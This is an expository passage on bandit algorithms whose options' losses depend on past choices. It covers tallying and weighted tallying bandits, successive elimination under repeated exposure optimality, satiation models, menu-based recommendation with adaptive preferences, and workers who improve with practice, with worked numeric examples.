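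Malik and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can do well on every weighted tallying bandit. Their example has two options and weights that halve with each round further back. Option A always gives a loss of 1, and so does option B, except at one secret value of B's weighted tally, where the loss is 0. Only one history produces that value, so the algorithm has to find a particular pattern of A and B over the previous m − 1 rounds and then pick B. Every failed attempt gives the same loss of 1, so the algorithm never learns whether it was close.

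Someone who knew the pattern could repeat it and have a loss of zero at least once every m rounds. An algorithm without that knowledge misses all of these successes until it finds the pattern, which takes on the order of 2^m rounds unless time runs out first. Its expected complete policy regret is therefore at least of order

min(2^m, T) / m

For m = 20 and a long enough run, this is about 52,000. A service that showed one film an evening and tested new histories without repeating any would need more than 1,400 years to try them all. The problem contains no noise, so more careful measurement would not help.

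The proof depends on a viewer who can switch from hating tonight's film to loving it because of a film from 19 evenings ago, even though, with halving weights, that film adds only about 0.000002 to the tally. If similar tallies led to similar losses, as they do in the free-throw example, one response would give the algorithm information about many histories, and the proof would no longer apply. So the result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible response curve, but it doesn't show that ordinary viewers are impossible to learn about. Malik and colleagues still allow the curves to jump, but they assume repeated exposure optimality, which removes the need to search through patterns.

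### When one film changes the liking of another

In both tallying models, the loss from a comedy depends only on past comedies. Nineteen horror films in a row affect it only by pushing older comedies out of memory. If the service files romantic comedies as a separate genre, nineteen of those have the same limited effect, although the viewer may well be tired of jokes by then.

Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026) study a model with such effects in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*. The model represents films and preferences as lists of numbers, as in matrix factorisation. Each film the viewer has recently seen strengthens or weakens her preference for its features, which changes her response to other films that share them. A parameter γ sets the direction and strength of this effect. Exposure increases liking when γ is positive and reduces it when γ is negative.

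In the model with γ = −1, watching one pure comedy halves the comedy preference of the viewer who started at 0.8 for comedy and 0.2 for drama. Her comedy preference falls to 0.4, and her drama preference stays at 0.2. Her score for a comedy-drama with the features (0.6, 0.8) drops from 0.64 to 0.40, even though she has never seen one. Ann and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, a service that always shows the film with the best immediate response keeps falling behind the best sequence by a steady amount per round, even if it knows the viewer's preferences exactly.

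This richer model can be easier to learn. In *Bellman-Centric Learning*, Liu and Jia (2026) allow recent picks to affect one another's results in almost any way, including through their order, yet they prove that memory only adds a term roughly proportional to m to the usual regret of order √T. In the tallying bandit, memory multiplies the regret, as the lower bound of √(mKT) shows. The results differ because Liu and Jia's algorithm is given the rule by which past picks change responses and only has to learn the fixed preferences underneath. They tested it on simulated data and on tasks in which a computer decides what to keep in its cache. Engineers know the rule for caching, but nobody has such a rule for a viewer's taste in films.

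### Changes that never fade

After m rounds without a drama, a viewer in a tallying model responds to dramas as if she had never seen one. An acquired taste therefore lasts only as long as she keeps watching. The model can't represent someone who learns to enjoy subtitled films and still enjoys them years later, or someone so upset by a film that she never watches the genre again.

The model also measures memory in rounds, so a user forgets nothing during a month away from the service. It uses the same memory length m for every option. Malik and colleagues suggest giving each option its own memory length, or letting the length change over time, but they leave both to future research.

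Setting m equal to T would make every exposure count until the end, but the lower bound would then grow as fast as T, so no algorithm could guarantee that its average loss would approach that of the best sequence. Earlier models allow permanent effects, but they get their guarantees by restricting the curves, for example by assuming that repetition only makes an option worse.

A fading memory lets the service experiment without changing the viewer permanently. If a run of dramas goes badly, the service can switch to something else, and the effect of the dramas is gone after m rounds. If the effects are permanent, the service can't find out how a year of comedies and a year of dramas would each shape the same person, because whichever it tries first changes her before she watches the other.

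## When can an algorithm still find the best option?

With recency weights and a memory length of 20, each genre can have more than half a million different weighted tallies, and perhaps only one of them leads to a good result. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through them by assuming there is one option the algorithm can repeat.

### An option worth repeating

Their assumption, repeated exposure optimality, concerns what happens when the algorithm picks the same option at least m times in a row. The weighted tally then reaches its maximum, w₁ + w₂ + … + w_m, and the expected loss stays the same for as long as the run continues. We can call this the option's settled loss. The assumption holds with slack α if there is an option x* such that, for every option x and every history of the last m rounds that ends with picking x,

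settled loss of x* ≤ loss of x after that history + α

If α = 0, no option's loss is ever lower than the loss x* settles at, while if α = 0.05, another option's loss may be lower in a given round, but by at most 0.05.

The viewer who needs ten dramas in a row meets the condition with α = 0, because her settled loss for dramas is 0. Anyone for whom repetition never makes an option worse also meets it with α = 0, since every option is then at its best once it has settled. The condition can also hold when x* gets worse before it gets better, and when the other options become boring.

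Suppose that α = 0 and that x* has a settled loss of 0.1. No round can have a loss below 0.1, so no sequence can average less than that. Picking x* every time gives a loss of 0.1 from round m onwards, so another sequence can do better only in the first m − 1 rounds. The algorithm therefore only has to find the option with the lowest settled loss, without learning the weights or the shape of any response curve. With ten options and a memory length of 20, that means estimating ten numbers instead of as many as five million.

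### Discard, record, eliminate

Successive elimination is the general form of the method from the two-genre example, which alternates options until one is clearly worse and then drops it. Malik and colleagues change it so that the algorithm picks each option in long runs. The designer has to supply M, an upper bound on the memory length. Each stage then works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one of the surviving options n times in a row and ignores the results. Because n is larger than M, this fills the memory with that option.
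2. It picks the same option another n times and averages the losses, which gives an estimate of the settled loss.
3. After doing this for every survivor, it drops any option whose average is above the lowest average by more than a set margin.
4. It starts the next stage, which is twice as long.

In stage s, n is KM × 2^s divided by the number of survivors, so each remaining option gets more rounds as others drop out. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

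In a made-up example, a service offers three genres and knows that the viewer's memory length is 5, so K = 3 and M = m = 5. The viewer gives up on 30 percent of comedies, regardless of what she has watched before. She gives up on 80 percent of dramas until the fifth in a row, when the rate drops to 10 percent and stays there as long as the streak continues. She gives up on 20 percent of documentaries if tonight's is at most her second in five evenings, and on 60 percent otherwise. If the service rotated the genres, documentaries would appear to do best and dramas worst, but the settled losses are in the opposite order.

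The algorithm's real margins are too wide for a short example, so this run uses 0.40, 0.23 and 0.16, which shrink at the right rate.

| Stage | Genre | Evenings ignored | Evenings recorded | Films abandoned | Average loss | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Comedy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | Stays |
| 1 | Drama | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Stays |
| 1 | Documentary | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | Dropped |
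| 2 | Comedy | 30 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | Stays |
| 2 | Drama | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | Stays |
| 3 | Comedy | 60 | 60 | 19 | 0.32 | Dropped |
| 3 | Drama | 60 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | Stays |

The algorithm keeps comedies in the second stage because they are only 0.20 worse than dramas, which is within the margin of 0.23. It eliminates them in the third stage because they are 0.22 worse and the margin has shrunk to 0.16.

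The first three stages take 420 evenings, and the fourth shows drama for the remaining 480. Under the viewer's true rates, these picks have an expected loss of about 148 over the 900 evenings. Showing dramas from the first evening would have had an expected loss of about 93, so the complete policy regret is about 55. Showing documentaries every night would have had an expected loss of about 539.

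With the real margins and a 5 percent chance of failure, the service couldn't have dropped a genre until it had recorded nearly 900 evenings of each, even if the viewer finished every film in one genre and none in another.

Filling the memory first also works with opponents in games. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent's strategy depends on the learner's last m strategies, so it stops changing once the learner has used the same strategy m times in a row.

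### What the guarantee covers

Malik and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the complete policy regret of this algorithm is at most

4KM + Km log T + 800√(KT log(2K log T / δ)) + αT

Each term covers a different source of loss:

- 4KM is the length of the first stage. The algorithm knows nothing yet, so the bound counts every one of these rounds as a complete loss.
- Km log T is the cost of warming up. Whenever the algorithm starts a new run, it may take up to m rounds for the loss to settle. There are at most K runs in a stage, and the number of stages grows with log T.
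- The square-root term is the cost of uncertainty, because the algorithm keeps picking slightly worse options until it has enough data to drop them. Apart from logarithms, this term grows like the regret of an ordinary bandit problem with no memory at all.
- αT is the cost of the slack, since some other sequence might do better than x* by up to α in every round. Unlike the other terms, it doesn't shrink as a share of T.

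Memory therefore adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. For the tallying bandit without the new assumption, Malik and colleagues had shown that regret must grow at least as fast as √(mKT). With ten options, a memory length of 20 and a million rounds, that is about 14,000. If α = 0 and M = m, the corresponding figure under repeated exposure optimality, √(KT) + (m + M)K, is about 3,600. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. The algorithm also needs little computation, because it only has to keep an average for each option instead of a huge list of schedules.

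Switching rarely reduces the loss because the modified algorithm has to warm up only once per run, and later runs are long. Ann and colleagues, who represent films and preferences as lists of d numbers, use blocks of fixed length and allow for up to m bad rounds at the start of each. Their best block length gives about √(dT/m) blocks, so the loss due to memory grows with √T. Liu and Jia's algorithm makes a new plan only when its data have become substantially more informative, which happens on the order of d log T times, and its loss due to memory is again a separate term.

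As with the tallying bandit, the bound is too loose to predict how well the algorithm would do in practice. With K = 5, δ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, the square-root term alone exceeds T, the most any algorithm could lose, until about 26 million rounds. At a million rounds, the bound is about 5 million.

Part of the problem is that the constants are larger than they need to be. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, which would justify margins one-eighth as wide. With those margins, the same proof would give a constant of 100 instead of 800, and the bound would become informative at about 400,000 rounds, which is still more than a thousand years at one film an evening.

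### Why the designer has to limit the memory

A high M is safe, but the algorithm spends more rounds filling a memory that may be short. Malik and colleagues prove that the algorithm would risk a large loss if it tried to avoid these extra rounds by working out the memory length for itself.

The proof compares two problems, which we can think of as two viewers. Both have a loss of 0.5 for every comedy and start with a loss of 1 for every drama. The first viewer's loss for dramas stays at 1, while the second's drops to 0 once she has seen M in a row. The service can't tell the viewers apart without showing M dramas in a row.

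Suppose that T = 1,000 and M = 200. If the service tests 200 dramas, it loses 100 more than it would have by showing comedies, and with the first viewer it gains nothing from the test. With the second viewer, if it never runs the test, it loses 500 by showing comedies. It would have lost only 199 by showing dramas from the start, so its regret is 301. If M is a fixed share of T, both the 100 and the 301 grow in proportion to T. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, for every memory length up to T. This is true even with equal weights, no noise and α = 0.

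A service can still protect itself only against shorter memories. If it sets M to √T, which is 100 for a run of 10,000 evenings, its regret grows roughly like √T for viewers with a memory length of up to 100, but it has no useful guarantee for viewers with longer memories.

Malik and colleagues also state a stronger corollary, that sublinear regret is impossible even if the guarantee can get arbitrarily worse as the true memory length m increases. Setting M = √T is a counterexample. When m is above √T, the regret is still at most T, which is less than m√T, so a guarantee of order mK√T still holds. The theorem behind the corollary avoids this problem because it also requires the regret never to exceed T/4.

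*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves a related result for games whose state changes as the players move. In general, an algorithm can't achieve low policy regret in these games when the opponent's memory is unbounded. Limiting the memory isn't enough to fix this, and the opponent's behaviour needs further restrictions.

Another way to rule out the second viewer's case is to assume that taste can't jump so late. In "rising" bandit problems, options can improve with each pick and never get worse. Researchers commonly assume diminishing gains, meaning that each improvement is no larger than the one before. If the first few dramas bring no improvement, the 200th can't bring a large one. According to *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024), the theoretical guarantees for these problems are impossible without this assumption.

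Rising bandits are hard even when gains diminish. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) proves lower bounds on the regret and offers an algorithm that estimates each option optimistically. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) notes that an algorithm from 2022 has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, in some cases.

### Simulated darts and racing drivers

Since the bound is larger than T at a million rounds, the practical case for successive elimination depends on simulations. Malik and colleagues compared it with three other algorithms:

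- EXP3 is a standard bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret.
- Batched EXP3, from the 2012 paper by Arora and colleagues, repeats each pick for a batch of rounds.
- A modified version of UCB, another standard algorithm, picks the option that could plausibly have the lowest loss. It repeats that option m times but learns only from the last result, so it may pay for warming up again with every observation.

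Successive elimination did best in every comparison. The main test with invented losses had five options, a memory length of 3 and a million rounds. Every pick had a loss of 0.5, except that one option's loss fell to 0.35 once the algorithm had picked it three times in a row. This setup favours UCB, because the best option's loss while it warms up is no higher than any other option's. Successive elimination also did best in ten variations with 10 or 15 options, including some where M was four times the true memory length. In a separate test, its regret grew in proportion to M or more slowly.

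Another test used five options, a memory length of 4 and recency weights that halve with each round further back. Malik and colleagues considered the best sequence too hard to compute, so they reported only how much more the other algorithms lost.

The darts tournament had 20 simulated players and a memory length of 2. Each player's chance of missing was between 0.68 and 0.72 on a first throw and between 0.58 and 0.62 on each consecutive throw after that. These ranges come from Wunderlich and colleagues' data on professionals, who throw three darts before a break. The longest runs in a million-round simulation involve more than 10,000 throws by one player, far more than in the professional data. Smith and colleagues measured only five attempts in a row.

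For the Formula One simulation, Malik and colleagues started with lap times from 1950 to 2022, covering 858 drivers and 1,120 races. They used only laps before a driver's first pit stop and required at least eight in a row. For each driver in a race, they fitted a curve in which lap times fall quickly at first and then more steadily. They suggest that times fall because cars get lighter as they burn fuel and drivers adjust to the track.

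They then chose ten pairs of drivers who were hard to tell apart by their final lap times. The main example came from the 2001 German Grand Prix, with K = 2 and m = M = 10. The algorithm chose one of the two drivers for each of a million laps, and the loss was that driver's lap time on a scale from 0 to 1. Successive elimination had the lowest regret for all ten pairs.

This is a strange model of racing because a driver who sits out ten laps returns to his first-lap speed, even though a car doesn't regain fuel by waiting. From the tenth consecutive lap on, his speed stays the same for as long as the algorithm keeps picking him. The steady part of the fitted curve can only go down, so it can't represent a driver who gradually slows.

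Malik and colleagues included one test with α above 0. The best option had a settled loss of 0.6, while another had a loss of about 0.36 if the algorithm had not picked it in the last three rounds. But after that pick, each of the next three rounds has a loss of at least 0.75. The average over the four rounds is therefore at least 0.65, so repeating the best option is still the best long-run policy. Repeating one option was the best policy in all of the simulations. They are good evidence that the algorithm finds the right option to repeat, but they don't show whether such an option exists for real viewers or workers.

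### When repetition is the wrong answer

Fatigue is the main gap that Malik and colleagues identify in their model. In strenuous tasks, they write, people may improve until they reach a "sweet-spot" and then get worse as they tire. The model can handle the improvement but not the decline.

Suppose that two image labellers each have a memory length of 20. Each labeller's error rate falls to 0.1 at a tally of 10, then rises to 0.25 at a tally of 20. If they take turns, each soon has a tally of 10, and together they make about 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. Successive elimination ends up giving every task to one labeller, who makes about 250 mistakes. The algorithm can't detect this problem because the good results all come early in a run, and it ignores those early results.

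Boredom can break the condition even if the viewer's favourite genre remains her favourite, because the condition compares x* with every option, including x* itself when it is fresh. Suppose a viewer's loss for a comedy is 0.1 if she watched something else the night before and 0.3 if she watched a comedy, while her loss for dramas is always 0.6. The loss for a fresh comedy is 0.2 lower than the settled loss for comedies, so α must be at least 0.2, and the bound allows for an extra loss of 0.2 every evening.

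This viewer should get comedies every night. The loss for a drama is 0.3 higher than for a settled comedy, and showing one lowers the loss for the next comedy by only 0.2. If her loss for dramas were 0.4, alternating would be better, with an average loss of 0.25 instead of 0.3. The slack is 0.2 in both cases, so a positive α isn't enough to tell whether variety lowers the average loss. Malik and colleagues show that the αT term is unavoidable for some small values of α, but leave open whether it is unavoidable for all values.

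The viewer who never wants the same genre two nights in a row is the extreme case. Both genres have a settled loss of 1 and a fresh loss of 0, so α is 1 and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Successive elimination would recommend the same genre for long runs, so it would fail her almost every night.

Malik and colleagues still expect that the condition may hold for some recommender systems. They suggest that a user might need to see a type of content several times before she knows whether she likes it. If she then doesn't see it for a while, she forgets the details and has to make up her mind again. In that case, the service should find out what she eventually prefers and keep showing it.

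This is plausible for an unfamiliar kind of music or a complicated series, but it leaves out the boredom that may set in after she has made up her mind.

Malik and colleagues present no data from recommender systems and call for an analysis of such data. Later research seems mostly to have changed the assumption instead. Liu and Jia mention that users tire of similar advertisements, but they rely on a known response rule rather than on repetition.

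A service could test the condition more directly by giving some randomly chosen users long runs of a single genre and others a mixture, then comparing how often each group abandoned a film. If users late in a run abandoned films more often than users given the mixture, whatever the run's genre, repeated exposure optimality with α = 0 would not hold for that audience.

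## What if people tire of repetition or choose from a menu?

Suppose a viewer likes comedies best but soon tires of them. A service that looks for one option to repeat will bore her, but breaks from comedies can keep her interested in them. To plan the breaks, the service needs to know how quickly she tires and how quickly her interest recovers. It may also have less control than in the models discussed so far, because many services show several items at once and let the user choose.

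### Tiring and recovering

Liu and colleagues give each option a satiation level, which rises when the algorithm picks the option and fades when it doesn't. Their model, the rebounding bandit, uses two equations for each option:

satiation = γ × (satiation in the previous round + u)

enjoyment = b − λ × satiation

Here u is 1 if the algorithm picked the option in the previous round and 0 otherwise. b is the viewer's enjoyment of the option when it is fresh, and λ sets how much satiation reduces that enjoyment. The retention factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) is the share of satiation that carries over to the next round. The full model also adds random noise to the satiation level. Unlike with losses, higher enjoyment values are better.

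Suppose a fresh comedy is worth 8 to the viewer and a fresh drama 7, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 4 for both. The table compares two plans for six evenings.

| Plan | Evening 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comedy every night | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 4.13 | 31.9 |
| Comedy and drama in turn | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.75 | 5.75 | 40.5 |

Alternating is the best of the 64 possible plans. With repetition, the value of each comedy settles at 4, half that of a fresh one, so repeated exposure is far from optimal for this viewer.

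A greedy, or myopic, rule picks whatever she will enjoy most tonight. In this example it finds the best plan, since she would enjoy a first drama (7) more than a second comedy (6), and every evening after that she would most enjoy the genre she didn't watch the night before. Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy rule is optimal when every option has the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise. In that case it cycles through the options in a fixed order, which a service could do without knowing any of these values.

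The greedy rule can fail when the options differ, because it doesn't account for how a comedy tonight makes every later comedy less enjoyable. If a fresh drama is worth only 5.5, the rule picks a second comedy on evening 2, because that comedy is worth 6. It produces the order comedy, comedy, drama, comedy, comedy, drama, for a total of 36.25. The order comedy, drama, comedy, comedy, drama, comedy has the same number of each and gives 37.38.

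Finding the best plan soon takes a lot of computation, since five options over 30 rounds allow about 10²¹ sequences. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a commercial solver needed 1,610 seconds to plan all 30 rounds. Planning in separate windows of up to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and gave similar total enjoyment. Each window's plan ignores how satiated it leaves people for the next, but satiation fades, so the loss of enjoyment where two windows meet is limited.

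### Learning how fast someone tires

A service doesn't know b, λ and γ in advance. Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan, which works in three steps:

1. It picks each of the K options about T^(2/3)/K times in a row. With ten options and 1,000 rounds, that is about ten times each.
2. It estimates the numbers from how far enjoyment has dropped since the first pick. For the comedies in the example, the drops are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, so each is half the previous drop plus 2. The half is γ, and the 2 is λγ, which makes λ equal to 4. With noise, the algorithm fits the line by least squares.
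3. It uses the estimates to plan the remaining rounds, one window at a time.

For long enough runs, the regret is at most of order √K × T^(2/3) × log T if the window is no longer than T^(2/3). This is a weaker kind of regret than complete policy regret, because in each window it compares the algorithm with the best plan for the viewer as the algorithm's earlier choices have left her. If the algorithm tires her of comedies in one window, it is compared in the next only with the best plan for a viewer who is already tired of comedies.

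The estimation step also assumes that the first pick reveals b exactly and each later pick reveals the exact drop, which is more than most services can observe. A service that sees only whether she finished a film would need many evenings to estimate a single drop, and her satiation would change in the meantime. The algorithm also learns by showing her the same thing over and over, which she dislikes.

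### Time since the last exposure

In the rebounding model, ten comedies in a row leave a user more satiated than one does. *Recharging Bandits*, which Immorlica and Robert Kleinberg published in 2018, describes a simpler model in which an option's value depends only on how long ago the algorithm last picked it. The value rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The two models give different results for a viewer who watches five comedies in a row and then takes one evening off. With the earlier numbers, her next comedy is worth about 6.1 in the rebounding model, compared with 7 if she had watched only one before the break. In the recharging model, it is worth the same in both cases because the break is equally long.

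This simplification makes planning easier. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) notes that the greedy rule always gets at least half of the best possible total in the recharging model. Kleinberg and Immorlica's planning method can get as close to the best total as the designer likes, but getting closer takes more computation.

The guarantee of one half depends on the shape of the recovery. Suppose a comedy is worth 1 if the viewer watched something else the night before but only 0.01 if she watched a comedy, and a drama is always worth 0. The greedy rule shows a comedy every night because 0.01 is more than 0, for a total of 1.99 over 100 evenings. Alternating comedies and dramas yields 50. The recharging model excludes this viewer because it requires enjoyment to recover fastest at the start, and hers jumps only after a night off.

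### Newer models of spacing

All of these models require a pick in every round, but an advertiser can also show nothing. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) studies when to show a fixed number of advertisements. The value of each advertisement is a benefit that depends only on how many came before it, minus the annoyance left over from earlier ones. A share δ of that annoyance remains after each unit of time, much like satiation in the rebounding model. Timing affects only the annoyance, so the best schedule minimizes total annoyance.

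Spacing advertisements evenly is often not the best schedule. If a ten-minute programme has four advertisements, with one at the start and one at the end, the best times for the middle two depend on how quickly annoyance fades. If half the annoyance remains after each minute, they should come at about 3.3 and 6.7 minutes, which is almost even. If 90 percent remains, they should come at about 1.4 and 8.6 minutes. If 98 percent remains, two advertisements should come at the start and two at the end, because one in the middle would be fairly close to all the others. Darmasubramanian and colleagues compared schedules only within their own model, so nobody has shown that viewers would find the bunched schedule less annoying.

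Ann and colleagues, whose model lets one film affect how much users like similar films, also prove a tighter guarantee for learning to space out recommendations. Earlier research had shown that one algorithm that plans in blocks has regret of at most order T^(3/4) over T rounds. They prove a bound of order √T for the same algorithm when responses are linear. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from about 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. They get the tighter bound by analysing each block as one joint decision, since the algorithm gets no feedback until the block ends.

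### Lunch menus

A company canteen repeats its offers to the same people and lets them choose. *Assortment Optimization Under History-Dependent Effects* (He, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) models the appeal of a dish as a base value plus a separate adjustment, positive or negative, for each of the last M days on which it was on the menu. A diner's chance of choosing a dish depends on its appeal compared with that of the other options, including eating elsewhere.

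They estimated the adjustments from purchase records at a corporate canteen in China and found that satiation lasted two or three days. Few estimates of recovery come from real choices, but this one is for dishes and may not apply to films. On held-out data, their menus earned about 10.4 percent more revenue than menus from a model without memory. The canteen managers' own menus had more variety than the memoryless model's but earned the least.

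Over a long enough period, the best plan repeats a cycle of menus. He and colleagues prove that the best cycle is one day longer than the diners' memory, under a condition that keeps a dish from returning while diners still remember it. If diners remember the last three days, the same menu would come back every fourth day. They also prove that planning is computationally hard in general when diners tire of dishes, but easy when past offers only make dishes more appealing.

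### A memory of choices

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a service that shows a user a menu of k items out of n and learns the user's preferences as they change. The user picks one item, and the service earns a reward for that pick, such as advertising revenue. Regret therefore measures the reward the service loses, not the user's disappointment. Rewards can change in any way from round to round.

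The user's memory vector, v, lists the share of her past picks that went to each item. A function f gives each item a preference score based on v, and her chance of picking an item is:

chance of picking item i = f_i(v) / (sum of the scores of all items on the menu)

Only the films she picks enter the memory, so a film that she sees on the menu every night but never chooses has no effect on her. The mere exposure experiments, however, suggest that seeing it could matter.

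In the 2022 model, all past picks count equally. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, add a discount factor, also written γ, that multiplies the weight of every past pick each round. If a user picks a comedy, another comedy and then a drama, and γ = 1/2, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Comedy then makes up 43 percent of her memory and drama 57 percent. With γ = 1, comedy would make up two-thirds. The memory effectively lasts about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 100 rounds for γ = 0.99.

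### What a menu can always bring about

A service can influence how often a viewer picks an item by changing what else is on the menu, though it can't make her pick it. Suppose it shows two genres at a time out of comedies, dramas and documentaries, and her scores for them are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. To get her to pick each genre a third of the time, the service can offer comedy with drama on a quarter of evenings, comedy with documentary on another quarter, and drama with documentary on the other half.

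If her scores change to 1 for comedies, 1 for dramas and 0.4 for documentaries, no mix of menus will lead her to choose all three equally often. Even with a documentary on every menu, she would pick it only 0.4/1.4, or 29 percent, of the time.

Agarwal and Brown define the set of everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions, or EIRD set. A mix of picks is in the set if, for every possible memory, some random choice of menus can produce it. If any history could give this viewer the second set of scores, the equal mix is not in the set. If every score is at least k/n, the set contains the equal mix of all items, so it is not empty. With menus of five items out of 100, that minimum is 0.05 on a scale up to 1.

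Regret is measured against the EIRD set because more ambitious targets are out of reach when every past pick counts equally. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how memory affects scores. A plan may pay off late, and only if the service commits to it early, before it can know the later rewards.

Experimenting also gets slower as the history grows. After 100 comedies, it takes 100 other films to bring comedies down to half of the viewer's memory. Raising them to three-quarters then takes 200 more comedies, and returning to half takes another 200 other films. The 2022 algorithm therefore learns the scores only for memories close to an equal mix and extrapolates to the rest. This works if the scores follow a simple enough formula, such as a low-degree polynomial. The algorithm's regret against suitable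 mixes in the EIRD set is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms.

### The diversity constraint

The 2022 paper also requires the user's picks to be varied. It measures variety by entropy, which is the sum of −v log v over all items, where v is an item's share of the picks. Using natural logarithms, four genres with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent have an entropy of 0.94. A minimum of 1 would rule out the second mix. The constraint applies to the whole history at the end of the run, so a week of only comedies is allowed if picks from other weeks bring the entropy up to the minimum.

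The constraint limits how far the service can narrow what a user consumes, and it also makes the problem easier to solve. Agarwal and Brown prove that if all scores are high enough, every sufficiently varied mix is close to one in the EIRD set, so the service can at least approximately produce it after any history. They argue that diversity and low regret therefore go together, because a service that avoids "rabbit holes" also avoids histories that are hard to reverse.

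This depends on users remaining fairly willing to pick any item. The 2022 algorithm requires every score to be at least k²/n, which is 0.25 for five items out of 100. Entropy also doesn't account for how similar the items are, so someone who divides her time equally among 100 videos promoting the same conspiracy theory has the highest possible score for variety.

### Long memory, short memory

When old picks fade slowly from memory, the service can measure a user's scores before they change much. Agarwal and Brown's 2024 algorithm uses this to compete with the EIRD set, pausing from time to time to measure the scores again. It assumes no formula for the scores, only that they change gradually with memory. If the memory length grows like T^c, for some c between 0 and 1, the regret is of order T^(1−c/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

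A stronger assumption lets the service go well beyond the EIRD set. Agarwal and Brown call preferences scale-bounded if each item's score stays within a constant factor of a number that rises linearly with the item's share of the user's memory. Liking then broadly increases with familiarity. If the memory is long but much shorter than the run, the service can compete with almost any mix of picks, including one in which the user picks the most profitable item nearly every time. It does this by gradually changing what is in her memory, which changes her preferences.

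A viewer who gets bored doesn't fit this assumption. If comedies make up 90 percent of her memory but her score for them has fallen to 0.1, the constant factor would have to be about nine, but the theorem allows at most 3.2 for menus of five items out of 100. So the broadest result applies only to people whose tastes follow their habits.

Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, treat the memory vector as a state that the service controls through its actions. Their main condition is that, from any state, the service can move to any nearby state or stay where it is. If the service knows how its actions change the state, its regret against the best fixed state is of order √T.

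When users have short memories, the service's mistakes wear off quickly, but the problem isn't necessarily easier. It is still manageable for scale-bounded preferences. The service keeps one item on the menu for a long stretch and fills the other places with the items least present in the user's memory. It then compares the results for different items. If the rewards rarely change, the regret is of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithmic factors.

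Without that assumption, the service may face more situations than it can learn about. When γ is below 1/2, the latest pick outweighs all earlier ones combined, so the memory vector encodes the exact order of recent picks. In Agarwal and Brown's proof, about log n recent picks matter, which gives on the order of n^(log n) possible memories. For 100 items and natural logarithms, that is about 1.6 billion.

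For each of these memories, a different, randomly chosen set of companion items gives the profitable item its best chance of being picked. Learning the right menu for one memory gives no information about the others, and each pick moves the user to a new memory. The regret therefore grows in proportion to T for runs of up to about n^(log n) rounds. More computing power wouldn't help, because the service lacks the observations to learn the menus. If the user had a long memory, the service could try many menus while the scores stayed nearly the same.

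Like the proof for the weighted tallying bandit, this proof relies on scores that can change sharply between similar histories, so it may not apply to ordinary users.

The best plan depends heavily on which memory model is right, and of these studies, only the canteen study estimates the memory of a taste from people's actual choices. The table compares the assumptions.

| Model | What is remembered | How it fades | Best plan |
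| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tallying bandit | Number of recent picks of the same option | Full weight for m rounds, then none | Repeats or alternates, depending on the response curve |
| Weighted tallying bandit with repeated exposure optimality (α = 0) | Recent picks of the same option, weighted by age | Any weights for m rounds, then none | Repeats one option |
| Rebounding bandit | All past picks of the same option | By the same proportion each round | Alternates if the options are identical; otherwise depends on how they differ |
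| Recharging bandit | Time since the last pick of the same option | Value recovers fastest at first | Usually alternates, so that options can recover |
| Bandit with memory, from Ann and colleagues | Features of the last m picks | Full weight for m rounds, then none | Repeating a well-chosen block is close to best |
| Advertisement timing | All earlier advertisements | By the same proportion per unit of time | Spaces them evenly if annoyance fades fast, bunches them if it fades slowly |
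| Canteen menus | Days on which each dish was on offer | A separate effect for each of M days, then none | Rotates menus in a cycle |
| Menus with equal memory | Each item's share of all past picks | Individual picks never fade | Mixes items, within the EIRD set |
| Menus with discounted memory | Each item's share of past picks, weighted by age | By the same proportion each round | Mixes items, or nearly repeats one if liking grows with familiarity |

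## What happens when handing out work changes the workers?

A crowdsourcing platform estimates its workers' accuracy from the tasks they do, and doing those tasks can make them more accurate. If the platform sends most tasks to the workers with the best records, they also get most of the practice. The others don't improve, and the platform stops collecting evidence about them.

Suppose two new image labellers each have a 50 percent chance of getting their first task right, gain one percentage point with every task and stop improving at 80 percent. The platform gives each of them one task, and the first labeller happens to get it right while the second gets it wrong. If the platform then always picks the labeller with the higher share of correct answers so far, the second never gets another task. Thirty tasks later, the first labeller is right 80 percent of the time, and the second would be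 right 51 percent of the time. The gap in skill is real, but it comes entirely from how the platform handed out the work.

The platform can also end up with the wrong worker. Suppose worker A is always right 60 percent of the time, while worker B starts at 50 percent and improves like the two labellers. Over ten tasks, B is expected to get 5.45 right and A 6, so trying B means losing 0.55 correct answers. B matches A on the eleventh task, makes up the loss by the 21st and eventually reaches 80 percent accuracy. Over 1,000 tasks, B would get about 795 right, compared with 600 for A. A platform using a greedy rule, which picks whoever is more accurate now, would choose A every time, even if it knew both workers' current accuracy exactly.

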